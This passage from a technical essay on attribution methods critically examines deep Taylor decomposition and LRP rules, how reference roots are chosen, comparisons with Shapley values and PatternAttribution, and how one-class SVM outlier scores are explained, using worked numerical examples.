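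Since $\theta_j$ is never positive, the model has the form of the one-layer network, and DTD can propagate relevance through it with the weights $v$ in place of $w$. The derivation assumes that $\theta_j$ is fixed, like a bias, although it depends on the activations $a_i$ through the relevances $R_l$. Montavon and colleagues justify this assumption by calling $\theta_j$ "only weakly dependent" on the inputs.

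The min-max model conserves relevance only up to its fitting error, and its training problem is not convex. The explanation also passes through the neurons $y_j$, which the original network doesn't contain. But the user can at least measure how far $\hat R_k$ is from $R_k$.

### A factor treated as constant

A large network may take weeks to train, and few users would want to train a further model for each of its neurons. The training-free relevance model avoids this by looking at what the $z^+$-rule has already done in the layer above. Under that rule, unit $k$ receives

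$$R_k = \sum_l \frac{a_k w_{kl}^+}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}\, R_l = a_k d_k, \qquad d_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}.$$

The activation $a_k$ appears in every term, so it comes out of the sum and leaves a factor $d_k$. The pooling unit needs similar treatment. Let $c_k$ be the ratio of its output to the plain sum of its detection neurons. The ratio is 1 if the unit adds them up, and the largest activation divided by the sum if it takes the maximum. Then

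$$R_k = c_k d_k \sum_j \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

If $c_k$ and $d_k$ are constants, this is the one-layer network multiplied by a positive number. That number changes the function's slope but not its roots, and it cancels from every fraction in the propagation rules. The pooling unit therefore divides its relevance among the detection neurons in proportion to their activations, and each detection neuron passes its share down by the $w^2$-, $z^+$- or $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, as before.

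If that rule is again $z^+$, each relevance one layer down is again an activation times a factor, so the same argument applies there. The argument would fail with the other two rules, because they can assign nonzero relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero, and zero times any factor is zero. Montavon and colleagues therefore require the $z^+$-rule in every layer except the first.

### How constant is the factor?

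The 2015 paper states without argument that $c_k$ and $d_k$ depend only weakly on the activations below. In the journal version, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) give an argument for this. The pooling ratio $c_k$ stays the same if all activations in the pool grow by the same proportion or swap values with each other. They suggest that independent fluctuations in a large pool amount to such swaps. Unit $k$ influences $d_k$ most directly through only one of the many terms in the denominator.

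These arguments cover typical fluctuations, but a Taylor expansion requires the effect of each activation separately. Suppose a max-pooling unit has two detection neurons with activations 3 and 1. The ratio of their maximum to their sum is 3/4, and treating this ratio as constant gives the second neuron a quarter of the relevance. But small changes in the second neuron's activation do not affect the maximum. Raising it from 1 to 2 leaves the output at 3 and lowers the ratio to 3/5.

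The argument about $d_k$ also passes over the numerator, which contains the relevances $R_l$. In the small network at the start of this section, the factor for $h_1$ is

$$d_1 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{h_1} = \frac{2}{3},$$

or the part of the excitation that is left after inhibition. If all the weights above were positive and there were no biases, this factor would be exactly constant. It varies when the same inputs drive both the excitation and the inhibition, as they do here.

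Sixt and Landgraf point out that the factor can't be constant globally, since a different input can produce a completely different output and so a different amount of relevance. They allow that it could be locally constant if the root stays in the input's linear region. Under the $z^+$-rule, however, the factor can vary even within that region. Around (1, 2) the small network is linear, with $f = 2x_1$, but $d_1 = 2x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ still changes with both inputs.

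### Digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested both relevance models on the two-digit MNIST task described earlier, this time using a network with two layers of detection neurons. The network summed the outputs of the 400 neurons in the first layer in groups of four to give 100 pooled units. Another 400 detection neurons took these units as input, and the network's output was their sum. They used the $z^+$-rule in the upper layer and the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule for the pixels, and trained the min-max model on the relevances that the $z^+$-rule produced.

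With the extra layer, sensitivity analysis and Taylor decomposition at the nearest root produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps, and Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues report that both methods assigned some relevance to the distractor digit. The heatmaps from the two versions of DTD covered the target digit more evenly and resembled those from the one-layer network. The training-free version conserved relevance fully, and the min-max version nearly did.

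The trained and training-free heatmaps were of similar quality, and the journal version presents this as a sign that the constant-factor approximation is valid in practice. This is weak evidence, because both models hold the influence of the upper layers fixed during the expansion, so their agreement can't show whether that step is valid. Conservation can't show this either, because the fractions in the training-free rules sum to 1 whether or not the factor is constant. The experiment was also an easy case, because with sum-pooling $c_k$ is exactly 1 and the relevances of the top detection neurons equal their activations, so the only approximation was $d_k$, in a single layer.

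The second experiment used two existing image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining them. Whole-model Taylor decomposition required too much computation for networks of this size. Montavon and colleagues applied the training-free method to photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons, with the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule in the first convolution layer and the $z^+$-rule everywhere else.

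These networks didn't meet the conditions of the derivation, so the method needed two repairs:

- Some biases were positive. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron and added it to the denominator of the rule. If the excitatory inputs to a neuron contribute 3 and the bias contributes 1, the inputs receive three quarters of the relevance. The bias keeps the rest, which never reaches the pixels.
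- Normalization layers rescale each activation according to the activity of others around it. The backward pass skipped these layers, as if they weren't there.

Neither repair comes from a Taylor expansion. With the first repair, the pixel relevances no longer sum to the output, which breaks the consistency that the propositions guarantee.

The heatmaps still looked good. They covered whole objects, whereas sensitivity analysis picked out a few pixels. They marked a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matchsticks, the wheels of a motorbike and both frogs in another picture. They mostly ignored the wood grain behind the matches and the grass behind the motorbike. On harder pictures, such as overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, a lot of relevance went to the background. In a close-up of a volcano's outline, relevance fell on both sides of the edge, which makes sense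 because detecting an edge requires both.

CaffeNet and GoogLeNet produced similar heatmaps, though GoogLeNet, the more accurate classifier, assigned more relevance to the object. Montavon and colleagues conclude that the method works regardless of architecture. But the heatmaps would also look alike if the rule's output depended more on the image than on the network, and judging eight photographs by eye can't show which explanation is right.

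### LRP-0, epsilon and gamma as expansions

The training-free model originally allowed only the $z^+$-rule in the middle of a network. Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in their 2019 overview of LRP, extended the same reasoning to the rules that people actually mix. Their relevance model for a neuron $k$ is the neuron itself, rescaled:

$$\hat R_k(a) = c_k \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big).$$

Here $c_k$ is a constant that makes the model equal to the true relevance at the actual activations. Montavon, Samek and Müller had already called such a unit a relevance neuron. The choice of reference point then determines which propagation rule the derivation yields.

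Expanding at the origin gives LRP-0. The gamma rule uses a root between the origin and the $z^+$ root, as described in the previous section. The epsilon rule expands at the actual activations scaled toward the origin by the factor $\varepsilon/(z_k + \varepsilon)$. The relevance model is still above zero there, so this point isn't a root. The epsilon rule absorbs the relevance that remains at this point.

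For an example, take the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ at (1, 2), with an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so that $c_k = 2$:

| Rule | Reference point | Relevance left at that point | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | (0.5, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (2/3, 2/3) | 0 | −2/3 | 8/3 |
| $z^+$ (gamma with $\gamma \to \infty$) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

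All of these rules return an activation times a factor, so any of them can be used in the middle of a network. But the assumption that this factor is constant holds better for some rules than for others. Under LRP-0 in a network without biases, the factor is the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron, so it is constant throughout a linear region, and the path to the origin stays in that region. The derivation is then exact at every depth, but in this case LRP equals gradient × input. Samek and colleagues consider the origin a poor reference because it is usually far from the input and causes spurious negative relevance.

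### Where the roots lie

Sixt and Landgraf examined what happens if DTD makes no approximation and expands the true relevance at every layer. Each root must then share a linear region with the input, as in whole-model Taylor decomposition. According to their first proposition, going layer by layer does not give the roots more room. At any layer, the region in which the relevance function has a constant gradient lies inside the linear region of the remaining network, from that layer up to the output.

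Their proof works down from the output, where relevance is the score itself and so has the same admissible region as the network. Each further layer composes the relevance function with another ReLU layer, and they argue that its admissible region must again lie inside the network's. A shorter argument works when relevance is conserved, because the relevances in a layer then sum to the output. A sum of linear functions is linear, so in any region where the output is not linear, at least one of the relevances is not linear either.

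The propagation rules don't guarantee that a root stays inside this region. To see how often roots fall outside it, Sixt and Landgraf built a network of three ReLU layers, with ten inputs, ten neurons per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. They didn't train it, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They drew 1000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1, computed the roots explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

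For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the gradients agreed for 38.70% of the roots, but the proposition requires 100%. LRP-0 and the $w^2$- and $z^+$-rules also fell short of 100%. For 13.85% of the gamma-rule roots, the network output was the same as for the original input. Comparing the input with such a root can't explain the output, because the output is the same at both.

The percentages are less informative than they look, because the test can err in both directions. Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can have equal gradients too, so the test may pass some roots that it should fail. It can also fail roots that do no harm. Consider $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 2$, where the two neurons have activations of 2 and 1. The first neuron's root is at 0, where the second neuron is off, so the gradient of $f$ just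 above that root is 1 instead of 2, and the test fails the root. Yet DTD is exact for this network, because the first neuron's relevance is linear down to its own root. The proposition concerns all of a layer's relevances together, but each expansion needs only one of them to be linear.

Sixt and Landgraf's text and pseudocode also place the roots differently. The distance from the input to the root is proportional to the neuron's weighted sum in the text's formula, but to the neuron's relevance in the pseudocode. The two are equal in the top layer but differ by the factor $c_k$ in lower layers. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, many of the points it tested in the lower layers were not the roots that the rules imply. Sixt and Landgraf checked their relevances against Captum, a software library of attribution methods, and found differences below $10^{-8}$, but this check wouldn't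 reveal the error because $c_k$ cancels from the relevances. Their general objection, that the rules choose roots without taking the layers above into account, still holds because it doesn't depend on the experiment's percentages.

### Expanding the relevance model instead of the network

A defender of DTD can answer that people who use the rules expand the relevance model, not the true relevance. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (2016), a workshop paper, bases the method on the fact that a single ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active. A relevance neuron has the same property, because it is a ReLU neuron times a constant. A root on the edge of its active set is therefore valid for the relevance model, however many kinks the rest of the network has in between. On this reading, the method does not need the condition that the gradient test checks.

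I think this answer is right about what the rules do, but it changes what the derivation proves.

 

The true relevance of a neuron is its activation times a factor that varies, so by the product rule its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j} = c_k\, \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_j} + a_k\, \frac{\partial c_k}{\partial a_j}.$$

The relevance model keeps the first part and drops the second. In the small network from the start of this section, the dropped part is at least as large as the kept part for each input. The $z^+$-rule divides the relevance of $h_1$ in the ratio of the inputs, which gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 4/3 to $x_2$. Expanding the true relevance, $2x_1$, along the same line to the same root at the origin gives 2 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The dropped terms are therefore 4/3 for $x_1$ and −4/3 for $x_2$.

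These cancel, so both explanations sum to 2, and a test of conservation can't distinguish them. Fitting the relevance model more closely to the true relevance wouldn't necessarily help either. Here the two functions agree at every point on the line from the input to the root. They differ only in how they change to either side of that line, which determines each input's share. The root lies on the boundary of the input's own linear region, so the error doesn't come from a badly placed root.

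For a real network, the size of the dropped terms is unknown. Montavon and colleagues give reasons to expect them to be small but don't bound them. The min-max model's fitting error measures only how well the model matches the relevance values, not their derivatives. The consistency propositions still hold for the relevance model at each layer, but they don't limit how far the resulting heatmap can be from a Taylor decomposition of the network's own relevances.

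Dropping these terms may be what makes the heatmaps better, since in the example the exact expansion gives the same answer as gradient × input, the noisy method that the other LRP rules were meant to improve on. If so, the improvement comes from the approximation, and Taylor's theorem gives no reason to expect it.

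## Does the theory single out one explanation?

In their comparison of methods, Montavon and colleagues say that each DTD rule has a "unique solution". This is true once someone has chosen a rule, because every rule comes with a formula for its roots. It doesn't follow that the theory selects the rule, and Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory does not. Their results apply to the exact recursion, without a relevance model, and depend on whether the roots move when the input changes slightly.

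### Roots that stay fixed

Take a layer with activations $a_k$, and treat the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron above it as a function of those activations. If this function is linear near the input, its slopes $g_{jk} = \partial R_j/\partial a_k$ are constants, and the message from $j$ to $k$ is

$$R_{k \leftarrow j} = g_{jk}\,\big(a_k - \tilde a_k^{(j)}\big).$$

Suppose the root $\tilde a^{(j)}$ stays where it is when the activations change a little. A small increase in $a_k$ then changes only the messages to neuron $k$, and the total relevance of the lower layer grows at the rate $\sum_j g_{jk}$. The total relevance of the upper layer grows at the same rate, by the definition of $g_{jk}$. So the gradient of the total passes unchanged from layer to layer. At the top the total is $f$, and at the bottom the slopes for input $i$ must therefore sum to $\partial f/\partial x_i$. If all first-layer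 neurons share one root $\tilde x$, the result is

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

With the root at the origin, this is gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf thus extend the known result for LRP-0 to any choice of fixed roots. They add that fixed roots would be a sensible choice, since a user would need to search for a root only once per linear region. DTD doesn't require the root to vary continuously, so it may jump at the border between two regions. This is a problem for DTD, which was meant to give explanations more stable than the gradient.

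The formula uses a single root $\tilde x$, although DTD allows each neuron its own. With separate roots, the relevance of feature $i$ is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ minus a constant that depends on the roots. This relevance still changes with the input exactly as gradient × input does, but the constant can shift its value, so even a feature with zero gradient can receive relevance.

### Roots that move

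If the root depends on the activations, the product rule adds a term to the derivative of each message:

$$\frac{\partial R_{k \leftarrow j}}{\partial a_m} = g_{jk}\left(\delta_{km} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_k^{(j)}}{\partial a_m}\right),$$

where $\delta_{km}$ is 1 if $k = m$ and 0 otherwise. The new term has no effect on the relevances of this layer. It matters one layer further down, where the next expansion uses these derivatives as its slopes.

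The small network from the previous section shows how much the method of choosing a root can matter. Its output is $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 2. The roots of the top neuron are the points $(t, t)$, which give $h_1$ a relevance of $h_1 - t$ and $h_2$ a relevance of $t - h_2$. The table compares three ways of choosing $t$. All three give $t = 1$ at this input, so $h_1$ receives 2 and $h_2$ receives nothing. For the next expansion, we look in each case for a root of $h_1$'s relevance on the line from the input to the origin.

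| Choice of $t$ | Relevance of $h_1$ as a function of the inputs | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 1$ (fixed) | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| $t = h_2$ (the $z^+$ root) | $2x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $t = 3h_1 - 8h_2$ | $-10x_1 + 6x_2$ | −10 | 12 |

The last choice follows all the rules of the exact recursion, although nobody would propose it. Other coefficients can produce any other pair of numbers that sums to 2. Sixt and Landgraf conclude more generally from their formula that DTD could justify any explanation, because the user may choose the root's derivative freely. They write that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient".

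If every reference point is a true root, each layer's relevances still sum to the output, so the user can choose how the output is divided but not its total. The extra terms also sum to zero over a layer, because the total relevance equals $f$ however the roots move. Arbitrary divisions are possible only because each neuron can have its own root. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ had to share one root in the input space, the formula for fixed roots would apply again and $x_2$ would get no relevance.

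Sixt and Landgraf's derivation also has a gap. They drop the second derivatives of the relevance functions, arguing that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. But the relevance functions are piecewise linear only if the roots above them are too. Under the $z^+$-rule with several excitatory inputs, the root depends on ratios of activations, and the relevance function is curved even inside a linear region.

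### Does the argument reach the rules in use?

The moving-root result applies to the exact recursion, which almost nobody runs. The training-free version models the relevance of $h_1$ as a constant times its activation, here $\tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 + x_2)$, whichever formula for $t$ is used. Because this version assumes a constant factor, it ignores the derivative of $t$, and all three rows of the table become identical to the first.

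So the objection, as stated, does not apply to the propagation rules that people use, but a simpler version does. It requires neither a moving root nor a second layer. The single neuron with weights (1, −1) has activation 1 at the input (2, 1). Its roots are again the points $(t, t)$, which give relevances of $2 - t$ and $t - 1$. With $t = 9$, the first input receives −7 and the second receives 8, and the expansion is exact.

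In practice, users choose among a handful of published rules, none of which would return −7 and 8 here. But people chose which rules to publish, and a justification of those rules needs to give a reason for excluding others.

### Smooth activations

Some of the trouble comes from the kinks of the ReLU, which confine each root to a small linear region. A smooth activation function such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, would remove the regions and allow an expansion at any point. Sixt and Landgraf show that this creates a different problem. With one activation $a$ and a root $\tilde a(a)$, the relevance is $R(a) = f'(\tilde a)\,(a - \tilde a)$, and the next layer down needs its derivative:

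$$R'(a) = f'(\tilde a)\,(1 - \tilde a') + f''(\tilde a)\,\tilde a'\,(a - \tilde a).$$

A second derivative of $f$ now appears. One more layer adds a third derivative, and a network of $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$, whose behaviour is poorly understood. According to the proof, LSTMs and transformers also have such terms.

The second derivative is multiplied by $\tilde a'$, so this term vanishes if the root is fixed. A smooth network with fixed roots would avoid accumulating such terms, but keeping only first-order terms would then leave a remainder at every layer. Softplus also never reaches zero, so a softplus neuron has no root.

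### Advice on choosing a root

The original DTD paper's main criterion for choosing a root is that the layer could receive it as an input. Sometimes only one root meets this criterion. For example, a neuron that adds two non-negative inputs and has no bias is zero only at the origin. But for the neuron with weights (1, −1), the earlier table lists four different roots inside its box.

Montavon and colleagues also want the root to be close to the input. Together, the two criteria would determine a single point, because a neuron's roots inside a box form a convex set, which has only one point nearest to the input. For the input (2, 1), that point is the $w^2$ root, (1.5, 1.5). The $z^+$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules miss it because they search only along one segment.

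Even the nearest root depends on how one measures distance. If $x_1$ is a length and someone records it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its values become ten times larger, so its weight must become ten times smaller for the neuron to compute the same function. The $w^2$-rule then gives $x_1$ about 1% of the relevance instead of half. LRP-0 and the $z^+$-rule are unaffected because they use only the products of weights and inputs, which stay the same.

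Samek and colleagues add that many roots are within reach in a high-dimensional space, but only those that are close enough and resemble real data are meaningful, and these are few. This describes well what one would want from a root, but it doesn't yet give a procedure for finding one, and the closed formulas of the standard rules use no information about what real data look like.

For deep networks, the 2019 overview of LRP replaced the original prescription, $z^+$ in every layer above the first, with a mixture of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma. Sixt and Landgraf find the overview's reasons (entangled activations and spurious variations) vague, and they quote its closing advice to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This is reasonable advice for a practitioner but hard to defend as a criterion for a correct explanation, since a person may find a wrong explanation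 easier to understand than a right one.

The developers of DTD do not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2022 critique, and work within the framework has continued. *AttnLRP* (2024) extends DTD to derive new rules for transformers. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes where to put the root and how to redistribute the bias as "core design choices" that DTD leaves to its users. This comes close to accepting that DTD does not determine a unique explanation, though the paper does not treat that as a defect.

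### The comparison with Shapley values

Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, which have a uniqueness theorem. Shapley's conditions are that

- the values sum to the payoff,
- two players who contribute equally to every group get equal values,
- a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and
- the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

Only one division of the payoff meets all four conditions. With absent features set to zero, the small network outputs 1 if only $x_1$ is present, 0 if only $x_2$ is present, and 2 if both are. This is the sum of two simpler games, one that has payoff 1 whenever $x_1$ is present and one that has payoff 1 only when both features are. In the first game, $x_2$ changes nothing, so $x_1$ gets the whole payoff. In the second, the features are interchangeable, so each gets half. Adding the games gives 1.5 to $x_1$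 and 0.5 to $x_2$, and the conditions determine every step. The general proof works the same way, because every game breaks down into simple games of this kind in exactly one way.

DTD's conservation property corresponds to the first condition, but DTD has no comparable further conditions that would single out one explanation. Some of its rules violate the condition on players who change nothing. Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, LRP has this property only for the standard rules on certain families of architecture.

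However, the theorem applies only once someone has defined the game, which for a neural network means deciding what an absent feature is. If an absent feature in the small network takes its value from (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 0. A user of Shapley values therefore has to choose a reference too. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that many attribution methods fix such a reference implicitly. But the Shapley user makes only one choice, in the space of inputs, where other people can inspect it and object. DTD needs a reference point at every neuron, and most of these are patterns of hidden activations that people don't normally see.

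Samek and colleagues say there is no accepted definition of an explanation or of the axioms it should satisfy, and they decline to propose one. They list three desirable properties: conservation, dependence on both the model and the data point, and a meaningful sign, so that negative relevance marks evidence against the prediction. The original DTD paper called for conservation and no negative relevance. The two lists, which come from overlapping groups of researchers, contradict each other on the sign, so it would be premature to derive a unique rule from either.

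### Learning the root from data

Kindermans et al. (2018), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, accept that infinitely many rules are possible and try to use data to choose among them. Their method, PatternAttribution, keeps the DTD framework but learns a search direction for each neuron. They treat an input as a signal, which the neuron's output measures, plus a distractor, which the trained weights cancel. A good root removes the signal and leaves the distractor in place.

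Their example has two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ the distractor. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. With $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Expanding at the origin gives relevances of 3 and −2. Most of the first relevance and all of the second come from the distractor, so both would grow in magnitude with $d$ even if the signal stayed the same.

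To find a better direction, Kindermans et al. require that whatever is left after removing the estimated signal be uncorrelated with the neuron's output $y$. For a linear neuron this gives

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)} .$$

Here $y = s$. If signal and distractor are uncorrelated, the covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is the variance of $s$ and that of $x_2$ with $y$ is zero, so $v = (1, 0)$. The root is $(3, 2) - 1 \cdot (1, 0) = (2, 2)$, the input with the same distractor and no signal. The relevances are 1 and 0. Every point $(t, t)$ is an input without signal that could occur in the data, so selecting this root requires keeping the distractor fixed as well as requiring the root to resemble real data.

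The method assumes that each neuron's signal lies along one fixed direction and is uncorrelated with the distractor. If $d$ tends to rise by 0.5 whenever $s$ rises by 1, the learned direction becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the relevances become 1.5 and −0.5, although $x_2$ still contains only distractor. The user also needs a representative sample of data to estimate the covariances, whereas LRP needs only the model and the input.

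Because the direction is learned from data, the same model can get different explanations for the same input. Suppose the data had the form $x_1 = d + s$ and $x_2 = d - s$. The neuron with weights (1, −1) would then output $2s$, and the input (3, 2) would consist of $s = 0.5$ and $d = 2.5$. The output is again 1, but the learned direction is (0.5, −0.5), so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each receive 0.5.

Kindermans et al. tested PatternAttribution on VGG-16 and report that it gave better explanations than earlier methods. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that its explanations, like those of some other methods, do not depend on the later layers' parameters.

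The most consequential claim of Kindermans et al. is that LRP does not give the theoretically correct explanation for linear models. Samek and colleagues take the opposite view: for a linear model, the products $w_i x_i$ satisfy all three of their desired properties. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both works. For the input (3, 2), the right answer is (1, 0) according to Kindermans et al. and (3, −2) according to Samek and colleagues. Because the model is linear, layers, kinks or approximations cannot explain the difference. The two answers fit different questions. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3, so the model uses $x_2$. But $x_2$ contains none of the signal that the output measures, so the −2 would mislead someone who wants to know where in the input that signal is.

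## How can an outlier score from a kernel machine be explained?

The rules derived so far apply to neurons in layers, but a kernel machine has no layers. One such machine, the one-class support vector machine, learns what normal data look like and flags whatever is unlike them. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) rewrote it as a small neural network with the same output so that they could apply DTD. They call this step neuralization in the 2020 journal version.

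### A score that goes flat

A one-class SVM maps each training example $x_i$ to a point $\Phi(x_i)$ in a feature space and looks for a hyperplane that separates these points from the origin:

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

The slack $\xi_i$ lets an example fall short of the threshold $\rho$, and $\nu$ controls what fraction of the examples do. With a kernel, the solution is again a weighted sum of similarities to the support vectors, here called $u_1, \dots, u_m$:

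$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j\, k(\lVert x - u_j\rVert).$$

The weights in this sum are positive and add up to 1, and the sum contains no labels. The machine classifies $x$ as an outlier if $g(x) < \rho$. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon scale the Gaussian kernel as $\exp(-\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which differs slightly from the formula given earlier.

For example, a machine with $\sigma = 1$ might have two support vectors, (0, 0) and (0, 2), each with weight 0.5. The input (3, 1) is at a squared distance of 10 from both, so $g = e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. The input (6, 1) is far more anomalous, with $g$ at about 0.00000001, but the two scores differ by less than 0.007 because $g$ flattens out towards zero away from the data. Dividing $g$ among the features would leave almost nothing to explain in the most extreme outliers, and the little that remained would be evidence of similarity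 to the data.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon therefore define two separate quantities. Inlierness has to lie between zero and some upper limit and fall to zero far from the data, and $g$ already does this. Outlierness can't be negative and has to keep growing far from the data, in proportion to some power $q \ge 1$ of the distance. For the Gaussian kernel they use

$$o(x) = -\log g(x),$$

which gives 5 for the input (3, 1) and 18.5 for (6, 1). The decision stays the same, since $g(x) < \rho$ exactly when $o(x) > -\log\rho$. The explanation divides all of $o$, including the part below the alarm threshold.

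### Inliers match something, outliers match nothing

The two quantities also require different networks. An image is normal for a collection of aeroplane pictures if it matches any of them, and an outlier only if it matches none. Detecting outliers by matching would require a template for every kind of picture without an aeroplane, and there are exponentially many kinds.

The inlier network computes the weighted similarities $s_j = \alpha_j k(\lVert x-u_j\rVert)$ in its first layer and adds them up in its second. This is the sum from the one-layer network of the original DTD paper, so the expansion at zero gives each support vector its own activation, $R_j = s_j$. In the example, each receives about 0.0034. (No input has zero similarity to every support vector under a Gaussian kernel, so this root exists only in the hidden layer.)

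The explanation of an inlier stops at the support vectors. If the machine has a single support vector $u$ and the input equals $u$, the score is at its maximum and falls off equally in every direction, so there is no reason to credit one feature over another. A user learns more from seeing which support vectors the input resembles.

An outlier's score, by contrast, is better explained by input features than by support vectors. From far away, two support vectors look much the same, so it matters little which is closer. The features show the direction in which the input departs from the data, which matters more.

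### Dividing a soft minimum

The outlier network for the Gaussian kernel has a layer of distances, each shifted by a constant, and a pooling layer:

$$h_j = \frac{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\alpha_j, \qquad o = -\log\sum_j e^{-h_j}.$$

Since $e^{-h_j} = \alpha_j k(\lVert x-u_j\rVert)$, $o$ equals $-\log g(x)$. The pooling function is a soft minimum because, if one $h_j$ is much smaller than the others, $e^{-h_j}$ dominates the sum and $o$ is close to that $h_j$.

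To expand $o$, we need a set of distances for which it is zero. Subtracting the same number $t$ from every $h_j$ lowers $o$ by exactly $t$, so subtracting $o$ itself gives a root. The derivative with respect to $h_j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{-h_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-h_{j'}}},$$

and it doesn't change along the way, because a common shift cancels from the fraction. The expansion therefore has no remainder, and support vector $j$ receives

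$$R_j = p_j\, o .$$

The $p_j$ sum to 1, so the relevances sum to $o$. In the example, both support vectors are equally far away, so each receives a relevance of 2.5.

The t-Student kernel, $k = 1/(a + \lVert x-u_j\rVert^q)$ with $a > 0$, falls off more slowly. Here the outlier score is $o = m/g$, where $m$ is the number of support vectors, and the network is

$$h_j = \frac{a + \lVert x-u_j\rVert^q}{\alpha_j}, \qquad o = \frac{m}{\sum_j 1/h_j}.$$

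The second layer is a harmonic mean, which small values also dominate. Multiplying every $h_j$ by the same number multiplies $o$ by that number, so the function is linear on the ray from the origin to the actual distances. An expansion towards the origin gives

$$R_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial h_j} = \frac{1/h_j}{\sum_{j'} 1/h_{j'}}\; o ,$$

and again the fractions sum to 1.

Under both rules, a support vector's share of the outlier score equals its share of the similarity $g$, because $e^{-h_j}$ and $1/h_j$ each equal $\alpha_j k(\lVert x-u_j\rVert)$ for their respective kernels. The inlier network divides its score in the same proportions. The rules therefore assign most of an outlier's distance from the data to the support vectors nearest to it.

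### From support vectors to features

The next step needs $R_j$ as a function of the features. For the Gaussian kernel, write $R_j = p_j(h_j + \varepsilon_j)$ with $\varepsilon_j = o - h_j$. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon treat $p_j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ as constants, so that only $h_j$ varies, and use the relevance model

$$\hat R_j = C_j\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 + D_j .$$

For the t-Student kernel they hold the factor $R_j/h_j$ constant and get the same form, with the power $q$ in place of 2.

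A first-order Taylor expansion at $u_j$ would return nothing, because the squared distance has zero gradient there. They use integrated gradients instead, starting from $u_j$. At every point on the line from $u_j$ to $x$, the gradient points along that line, so its component for feature $i$ is proportional to $x_i - u_{ij}$. Integrated gradients multiplies this by the change in the feature, which is also $x_i - u_{ij}$. Each feature's share is therefore its squared difference from the support vector:

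$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ij})^2}{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\,\big(R_j - \max(0, D_j)\big).$$

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, get the same proportions from a second-order Taylor expansion at $u_j$.

In the example, $D_j$ is zero and the input differs from the support vectors by (3, 1) and (3, −1). Nine tenths of each 2.5 goes to $x_1$ and one tenth to $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives 4.5 in total and $x_2$ receives 0.5.

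The relevance of 4.5 for $x_1$ makes sense, since both support vectors have $x_1 = 0$ and the input has $x_1 = 3$. The 0.5 for $x_2$ is more surprising, because $x_2 = 1$ lies midway between the support vectors, and for this machine no other value of $x_2$ would give a lower outlier score. The feature receives relevance because the method compares it with 0 and with 2, finds a difference of 1 each time, and doesn't account for the possibility that a value between them might be normal.

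In other cases this is desirable. If the second support vector is at (0, 20) instead and the input is (0, 10), the outlier score is 50, and $x_2$ is plainly the reason. Yet the gradient is zero, because a small step towards one support vector is a step away from the other. Sensitivity analysis would therefore assign zero relevance to both features, whereas the method above assigns all 50 to $x_2$.

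### What is held constant, and what gets lost

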